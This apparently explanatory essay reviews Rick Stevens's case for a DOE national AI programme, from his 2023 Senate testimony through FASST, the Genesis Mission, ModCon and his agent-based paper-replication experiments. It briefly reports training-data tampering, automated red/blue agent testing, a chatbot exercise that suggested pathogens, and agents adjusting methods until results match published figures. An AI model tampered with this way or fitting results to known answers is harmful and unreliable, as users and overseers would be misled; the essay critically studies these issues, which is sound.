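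Stevens wanted researchers to use commercial AI as much as possible where it was the best tool and secrecy was not a concern. But he gave three reasons why it would not be enough.

Stevens wrote that DOE had thousands of times more scientific data than the largest AI models were trained on, and that commercial systems would never be deeply trained on it. He was probably right about the volume. A single microscope experiment could produce several hundred terabytes, while Carter and colleagues put the training data of foundation models at the time at gigabytes or terabytes. But a terabyte of similar images may be less useful for training than a shelf of textbooks, and the laboratories still had to put much of their data into a usable form. His prediction about commercial systems also depended on future contracts, since DOE could have chosen to let a company train a model on its unclassified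 data.

To trust a model in critical uses, such as running a complex machine on which lives depend, Stevens wanted known training data and outputs that people could check on a large scale. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data for GPT-4, its best model in 2023, so outsiders could not tell whether it had solved a test problem or been trained on the answer. A laboratory that trained its own model could tell, but it would still not know why the model gave a particular answer, or whether the model had learned a pattern that would fail in a new situation. The 2020 report had listed both problems as unsolved, and they were just as hard for DOE as for a company.

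Security was Stevens's best argument for a national AI programme. Weapons scientists could not type secret data into a chatbot that ran on a company's computers, and Turk also saw a need for classified models (*Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, 2023). However, DOE could run a model inside a secure site without having trained it from scratch. Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi that Stevens cited as foreign competition, was already free to download. The security case for DOE training its own model rests on a narrower worry, raised by Carter and colleagues, that someone could tamper with a model's training data so that it gives wrong answers.

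The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits poorly with Stevens's own numbers. He wrote that the leading AI groups each had about 1,000 researchers and developers and spent millions of dollars on computing time. The Exascale Computing Project was about the same size, with over 1,000 people. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion today. Turk pointed out another difference, that DOE was "not starting from zero" on AI.

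DOE also had less computing power to spare than its plans suggested. Carter and colleagues expected Frontier and Aurora to provide nearly five times the capacity of OpenAI's system by late 2023, but only about half of Aurora was running that November. Both machines also had to serve scientists in many fields, and according to the same report, training a model like GPT-4 took months of dedicated time on an exascale computer.

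Together, Stevens's reasons make a good case for a public institution that can run, adapt and test powerful models in secure places, but a weaker one for DOE to train a rival to GPT-4.

### What he said about the risks

Manchin opened the hearing by describing an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named companies that were unlikely to screen orders. Stevens raised a similar concern, writing that a small group working in secret with sufficiently powerful AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat.

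Puglisi was more cautious about the exercise, saying that many steps, including much of the biology, lie between having a genetic sequence and causing harm on a large scale. This objection is important because a list of instructions does not give anyone the skill to grow a virus, but it does not remove the danger. The chatbots had also advised people without laboratory skills to hire a contract research company, and Stevens was writing about future tools and a determined group, which might include trained biologists.

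When Manchin asked what the laboratories could do, Stevens named two tasks, one of which was to assess the risks of AI models much faster. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a framework for this, but it relied on human reviewers. Stevens said that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China. A team that needed a month for each model would take more than 80 years to assess 1,000. He therefore wanted to use supercomputers and other AI systems to do much of the checking. For example, one model could write thousands of dangerous requests, and another could judge the tested model's answers. He says in *Sen. Cantwell Witness Q&A* (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2023) that the laboratories had set up working groups on risk assessment, with NIST taking part.

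The count of 1,000 makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because only a few of these models were near the frontier and human experts could have examined those first. Automated checking also has a weakness in that the model acting as judge may be wrong.

The other task was alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what people want and avoid what they do not want. "We don't know how to do it," Stevens said, referring to companies, laboratories and universities. He called it a fundamental research problem and wanted the national programme to work on it.

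Manchin also asked how to put the cat "back in the box". Stevens did not think anyone could. He said that every person would have a very powerful AI assistant in their pocket within a few years, and that society had to learn to detect and reduce harmful uses "before something dramatically bad happens".

He reasoned in the same way about disinformation. He supported watermarks, hidden signals that identify a text or picture as AI-generated. But when Senator Angus King asked about requiring labels by law, Stevens called the approach flawed, because someone using an open model in Russia or China could ignore an American law. He thought recordings of real events would eventually have to be authenticated instead.

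### Racing to lead while reducing risk

Stevens wanted the United States to build extremely powerful AI before other countries did, but he also said that nobody knew how to align such systems. He wrote that after training a model, developers need many months to refine it, evaluate it and improve its safety and alignment. A country trying to be first is likely to shorten that period.

Stevens replied that reducing risk is part of leading in AI. He said the country that best understood the technology's dangers would shape the world everyone else had to live in. His proposed programme included research on AI safety, human oversight "from the start" and work towards international norms. He also believed that AI would spread even if the United States held back.

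The reply is fairly convincing on misuse by others. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a government needs weapons experts, secure computers and access to strong models, and DOE has the first two. The reply is less convincing on alignment, because a country can lead in AI and still build a system it cannot control. No senator asked Stevens what DOE should do if a powerful model were ready before the safety research was, and he did not address the question.

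He also called DOE a "trusted neutral party" that could assess other developers' models, but it would have been less neutral once it was competing with those developers. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of DOE's predecessors, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted. The conflict in Stevens's plan was milder, since DOE would develop the tests and offer them to separate regulators.

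The hearing offered little proof that the United States was behind. Manchin compared a forecast of over $26 billion a year in Chinese AI investment by 2026 with current US government spending of about $3.3 billion. Stevens estimated China's public investment in 2023 at $2 billion to $9 billion, but warned that firm numbers were hard to get. When Senator John Barrasso raised the risk of espionage by Chinese scientists at the laboratories, Stevens defended the screening process and said that over 60% of computer science graduate students in the country were born abroad. Without them, he said, the United States would not have the workforce to build advanced AI.

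### FASST in Congress

At the same hearing, Turk presented a proposal called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). According to Taylor (2023), it drew in part on the laboratories' 2023 report. Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise FASST on 10 July 2024. The bill also called for a strategy on AI in the energy sector and for rules to connect new power plants to the grid faster (Axios, 2024).

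The bill would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years and required DOE to evaluate the risks of AI, according to *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. The $12 billion total was more than six times Manchin's figure for the exascale programme. A week after the senators introduced the bill, DOE published its plans for FASST and promised to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that DOE could not do so without money from Congress.

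Manchin's committee sent an amended version of the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) to the full Senate on 21 November 2024. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. DOE returned to the idea of a national programme later that year with the Genesis Mission.

### AuroraGPT and the Trillion Parameter Consortium

Argonne had already started on models of its own. In May 2023 it announced with Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise that it would train a series of foundation models for science on Aurora, a project that became known as AuroraGPT. It planned to train them on ordinary text, computer code, scientific papers and structured data from fields such as biology, chemistry and physics, so that scientists could use them to design molecules or suggest experiments.

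The largest model was to have up to a trillion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A parameter usually takes up two bytes, so the finished model would fill 2 terabytes. Each of Aurora's graphics processors has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Earth-system model that Argonne's researchers trained on Aurora. Storing the finished model would therefore take 16 processors. Training takes about eight times as much memory, because the computer also has to store how each parameter is changing, so it would need at least 125 processors. In practice developers use thousands, because training would otherwise take far too long.

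AERIS is a specialised model, much closer to the surrogates in the 2020 report than to a digital expert. It shows that Aurora can train large scientific models, but not that a general model from a national laboratory can compete with commercial ones.

Stevens also helped start the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which laboratories, universities and companies from several countries launched in November 2023. Few institutions could afford to train a trillion-parameter model alone. The members share expertise in preparing data and in training and testing models, decide which tasks to take on together, and leave the rest to smaller groups. They also want to train more researchers in this work.

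### The 2024 interview

In AIwire's *Argonne's Rick Stevens on Energy, AI, and a New Kind of Science*, in June 2024, Stevens described the plan for FASST as "a handful of very capable foundation models", each an expert in one field. One might know everything about power grids, from the engineering to the regulations. Another could help with the paperwork for a nuclear reactor licence, which can take more than five years. This plan matches what he and his co-authors proposed in 2023, though it sounds more modest than a super-intelligence for science.

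Stevens said more than he had before about AI's ordinary mistakes. Asked how anyone could safely use AI in something like a nuclear reactor, he replied that humans get things wrong too, and that engineers should study how existing systems fail. He compared AI to a baseball player who hits many home runs but also strikes out a lot. One remedy is for a model to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right. Of the answers it rates as 90% likely to be right, about 90% should be correct. Getting models to do this reliably was still a large area of research.

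He was also cautious about what AI had discovered so far. The interviewer mentioned a model trained on basic results in quantum mechanics that then formed salt crystals without being given any information about them. Stevens answered that "we already knew about salt crystals", and that the real question was whether a model could predict something unknown.

In the interview, which was about energy, he did not return to pathogens or the race with China, but this does not show that he had changed his mind. He was as ambitious about hardware as ever, and said that FASST was heading towards machines of 100,000 "AI exaflops", a measure that counts the less precise arithmetic used to train AI.

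## The Genesis Mission and AI agents in research, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Stevens had spent six years arguing for a national AI programme, but DOE's laboratories were slow to get the computers for it. That November, Don Clark reported in the New York Times article *To Meld A.I. With Supercomputers, National Labs Are Picking Up the Pace* that laboratories such as Argonne often took five years or more to develop a supercomputer suitable for AI research, while Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were installing large AI systems in months. Argonne's Aurora took even longer, opening to researchers almost ten years after DOE announced the first contract.

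### Solstice and Equinox

On 28 October 2025, Argonne announced plans to build a group of AI computers with technology companies. Equinox was to have 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors and start operating in 2026. Solstice was to have 100,000, compared with about 64,000 graphics processors in Aurora. Three smaller systems, Minerva, Janus and Tara, were for running finished AI models and for training staff. That week, DOE announced nine new supercomputers for three laboratories (Zhang 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*).

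DOE had ordered Aurora with a chip that was not yet available, and had to wait for it. In the new partnerships, government and industry share the investment and the computing power, which DOE said would bring machines online faster, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. NVIDIA, AMD and the cloud company Oracle agreed to pay some of the costs, according to *The US DOE accelerates its approach to equipping national labs*, Ben's Bites' summary of Clark's article. A laboratory can therefore start before Congress has paid for a whole machine, and it can use chips already on sale.

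In return, the laboratories give up some of the computing time. The partners disclosed few of the terms, so it is hard to tell how much. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who works for the storage company VAST Data, noted that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would be located. Argonne has since said that both machines will be on its campus, with Equinox in the building that already houses its supercomputers.

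Neither machine seems to have opened by late November 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages" in June. In May, gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, an AI-written summary of an NVIDIA blog post, said Equinox was already under construction, but Argonne is the better source on its own machines. On 20 November, Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, described Lux, at Oak Ridge, as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Lux opened about 13 months after DOE announced the nine machines, so the partnerships can be much faster than the old method, though Argonne has yet to match that speed.

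The gentic.news summary also describes Solstice as using Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, for a total of 5,000 exaflops. That figure presumably counts the less precise arithmetic used in AI, so it isn't directly comparable to Aurora's one exaflop on the standard test. It is a twentieth of the 100,000 "AI exaflops" that Stevens envisioned in 2024 for FASST.

### The Genesis Mission and its money

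President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE) leads it, and its director is Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. Much of this appeared in Stevens's 2023 testimony, including the comparison with the Manhattan Project. DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) promises "the world's most powerful scientific platform", which is close to what DOE had promised for FASST. Stevens calls himself "one of the leaders of Genesis", but his formal post is director of ModCon, the part of the mission that develops AI models and prepares data.

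In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected the first Genesis Mission projects, nearly 300 in all, from applications from all 50 states, according to its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by November. Companies had committed a further $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models.

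Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's office for AI and quantum technology. A Senate committee's draft allowed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, about a fifth of what the failed FASST bill would have provided each year. In early December Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, and DOE was operating at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale without Congress.

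The shortage led to a dispute over the source of the money. Some reports alleged that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, which Gil disputed in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

Genesis has drawn two separate complaints. The first is that officials moved money that Congress had meant for other research, which only DOE's accounts could settle. The second is that Genesis leaves less money for other research, and the budget figures give this some support. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day the government made the pledge, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. If the pledge comes out of that total, other fields will lose money even if officials don't divert any funds that Congress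 meant for them.

### ModCon

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, brings together all 17 DOE laboratories with companies and universities. Court Corley of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is Stevens's deputy there. Its four core teams supply tools, data and contracts to "model teams", each of which builds AI for one field. The core teams do not make scientific discoveries themselves. The table shows the teams' progress as of April 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026).

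| Core team | In place | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools (BASE) | Software for updating models with new data; a large test of AI agents on Aurora | Use of the updating software at scale |
| Scientific workflows (BPSW) | A survey with 144 responses on how laboratories use AI; over 330 "cards" describing models and agents | A public ranking of models on scientific tasks; training courses |
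| Data (DBS) | Access to eight catalogues with petabytes of data; a first standard for describing datasets | Automatic preparation of data for AI |
| Partnerships (IPPF) | Standard contracts for working with companies; a common framework for all 17 laboratories | Turning project plans into signed agreements |

Most of this work is preparatory. The data team's part matters most for Stevens's original argument, which relied on DOE's huge store of scientific data. Before a model can learn from a dataset, someone has to find the data, put it into a standard format and record what each number means. In November 2026 Gil told Wilkinson that this still required "a huge amount of effort".

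The core teams' tools are meant to run on the American Science Cloud, which links the computers, instruments and datasets of 12 laboratories so that a researcher at one can use a model or dataset from another. The idea resembles the "grid" that Stevens and Ian Foster worked on in the 1990s. Foster now leads ModCon's work on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps, using software tools, to finish a task.

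#### The model teams

ModCon started with 16 model teams, seven led from Argonne, according to the Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026). Their subjects resemble the fields that Stevens and his co-authors picked in 2023. One team is building a foundation model for nuclear fusion, and another is building a model for planning and running the power grid. A third, Prometheus, aims to have AI design, manufacture and operate nuclear reactors "with minimal human intervention", and promises savings of billions of dollars per gigawatt.

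Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes nearly all of this work in the future tense. The teams had software demonstrations ready in March 2026 but were still far from goals such as a cheaper reactor. When the workflow team asked them what they most needed from AI research, the most common answer was surrogate models, which quickly approximate slow simulations and were a recurring topic in the 2020 report. Seven teams asked for these models, while only two asked for help generating hypotheses.

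#### "Self-improving" models

ModCon uses the phrase "self-improving AI" in a much more limited sense than the usual one of a system that redesigns itself to become more intelligent. For example, when a model predicts the intensity of the pulses in an experiment, a program called APEIRON compares the predictions with the measurements as they come in. If the two diverge, perhaps because someone has adjusted the equipment, the program trains the model further on the new data.

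The cancer models from Stevens's group lost much of their accuracy on data from unfamiliar laboratories. A model that keeps learning could recover some of that accuracy, but only after new measurements arrive. A faulty sensor also makes predictions and measurements diverge, and a program that cannot distinguish a sensor fault from a model error will train the model on faulty data.

Argonne says that ModCon is "building and deploying" self-improving models. In April, scientists could connect their models to APEIRON, but deployment at scale was still in progress.

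#### Safety, security and assurance

A group under Nathan Hodas, also of Pacific Northwest, is developing AI agents that examine the model teams' work. The first agent reads a model's code, design and sample outputs and writes a file on it for the other agents. Another estimates how uncertain the model's answers are, and a third helps the developers understand why the model gives those answers. A "red" agent looks for ways to attack the model, and a "blue" agent defends it. The developers get a report with suggested changes and can have the agents run automatically whenever they alter the code.

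Stevens had asked for this kind of automated checking in the Senate, and the AI that does the checking can still be wrong. DOE's April presentation says the group is aiming for frameworks that "guarantee safety and security", but it reports no results from the agents, and finding vulnerabilities does not prove that none are left.

The group also has a narrower job than the one Stevens described to the senators. Its agents can help show whether a model of a power grid is reliable and hard to tamper with. DOE's two presentations on ModCon do not mention the dangers he stressed, such as a commercial chatbot helping someone make a pathogen.

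### Can AI agents replicate published science?

Stevens has also been experimenting with agents himself. In *Building the Future of AI*, a talk at OpenAI's forum that OpenAI posted in July 2026, he presented the results of his agents' attempts to reproduce about 200 papers from DOE's laboratories (Stevens, 2026). He wanted to know what a Genesis platform would have to provide, and how DOE should divide its money between people, computers and AI use.

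DOE's ten science laboratories have published about 250,000 papers since 2000, of which roughly 100,000 are freely available. The agents downloaded these and separated the computational and theoretical papers from those that required laboratory experiments. Stevens then had the agents choose computational papers at random from about 20 fields. He did not exclude papers that needed a lot of computing.

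His main agent, Ollie, runs on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use a computer. The language model behind it could be one of OpenAI's GPT models or one from what Stevens jokingly called "the Arch Enemy", presumably Anthropic. He did not name the versions. Ollie usually had about 20 other agents working under it, and together they handled a paper as follows:

1. They read the paper and made a plan.
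2. They looked for the data and the original code. If the code was not available, they looked for a similar open-source program, and if they found none, they wrote their own.
3. They ran the calculations on any of about 20 computing systems, from machines in Stevens's house to Aurora.
4. They worked through the paper section by section and compared their results with the published ones.
5. A scoring agent gave up to ten points for coverage, meaning how much of the paper they had reproduced, and scored how well their numbers and figures agreed with the originals.

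The averages were about 7.5 for coverage and 8 for agreement. The only perfect scores went to theory papers, for which the agents had to derive formulas or check proofs. Papers with open code, public data and calculations small enough for a workstation were almost always reproducible. The agents struggled when the code was proprietary, when they had to train a difficult model, or when the work needed too much computing time, since Stevens would not let them use a million processor-hours on one paper.

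In one case, the agents had to simulate a fuel igniting. Their first programs modelled the wrong kind of flow and nothing ignited. They eventually worked out why, found a different version of the code and reproduced the result in a couple of hundred GPU hours.

Another paper was a few days old, and its authors had not yet posted their supplementary data. The agent emailed them for the data and received it a day later. The agent still could not reproduce one result, so Stevens told it to look for a mistake by the authors. After about a hundred attempts, it found an error that reproduced their figures exactly. Stevens concluded that journals should make this kind of replication part of peer review.

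These results are impressive, but the scores are hard to interpret. An AI agent did the scoring, using a rubric that agents had written, and Stevens did not mention any check of the scores by human experts. He called the results "experimental anecdotes". The agents could also see the published answers throughout, which Stevens intended because he would set the task the same way for a graduate student. An agent can therefore try a hundred variations of its method until the numbers match, which can reveal an author's mistake but can also produce the right figure for the wrong reason.

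The experiment also left out most of DOE's science. Stevens estimates that about 10,000 of the department's 40,000 scientists and engineers do computational work and the rest are experimentalists.

#### What it would cost

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Stevens had used about 20 billion tokens on roughly 100 papers, or about 200 million per paper. He next wanted to use 200 to 300 agents to reproduce 1,000 papers in ten days, and he expected 70% to 85% of the attempts to succeed. Amazon seemed likely to pay for this larger effort.

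New research would use more tokens than repeating old work, because nobody knows in advance which calculations will be useful. He guessed 10 to 30 times more, or 2 to 6 billion tokens per study. He and his colleagues estimated that DOE would need about 100 trillion tokens a year to make its scientists several times as productive. Divided among 40,000 people, that would give each person 2.5 billion tokens a year, enough for about one new study at the low end of his range.

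DOE could not supply that with its existing computers. In the ModCon test on Aurora, 2,048 of the machine's 10,624 nodes processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes using Llama 3.3, an open model Meta released in 2024. At that rate, processing 100 trillion tokens would occupy all of Aurora for about eleven months, leaving hardly any time for the scientific calculations, and the model would be much weaker than the best of 2026. This helps explain why Genesis relies so much on companies for computing time.

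Agents also strain shared machines in a different way. In *SC'26 recap* (2026), Lockwood described a study by Zheng and colleagues at Harvard, who recorded what people and agents did on a supercomputer's login nodes, the computers through which all users enter. Agents ran file-handling commands 49 times as often as people did. Lockwood suggested that the models learned from programmers working on their own laptops, where heavy disk use affects nobody else. He found that some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared.

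### The 2023 forecasts

Stevens told the Senate in 2023 that commercial models would "never be deeply trained" on DOE's data. That has been true so far, but "never" now looks too strong. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first members of the Genesis Mission's consortium, and ModCon had standard contracts for projects that use sensitive or unpublished data. DOE now largely decides whether a company trains a general model on that data.

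The forecast, part of Stevens's case that commercial AI would not be enough for science, also seems less important now. His agents ran on commercial models and, in a small sample of about 200 DOE papers, often reproduced the published results without such training. They could do this because an agent can download a dataset and analyse it when needed. The argument still applies to classified work and to data that agents cannot access. Stevens complained in his talk that over half of the laboratories' work never appears in the open literature.

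He was right that people would soon carry a very powerful AI assistant in their pockets. Anyone with a smartphone and an internet connection can now use a model far better than GPT-4, although many people still do not. Lockwood reported that researchers had started running the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on supercomputers without waiting for their institutions, which surprised the supercomputing centres.

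Stevens said of alignment, "We don't know how to do it", and that is still true at the end of 2026. Developers have become better at getting models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but they have no method that works reliably, and a mistake matters more when the model can act. Stevens's agents could send email to strangers and start jobs on a machine with more than 60,000 graphics processors. He said they had "proper supervision" but did not describe it. The talk was about productivity and did not cover alignment, pathogens or loss of control, so his Senate testimony remains the fullest account of his views on those risks.
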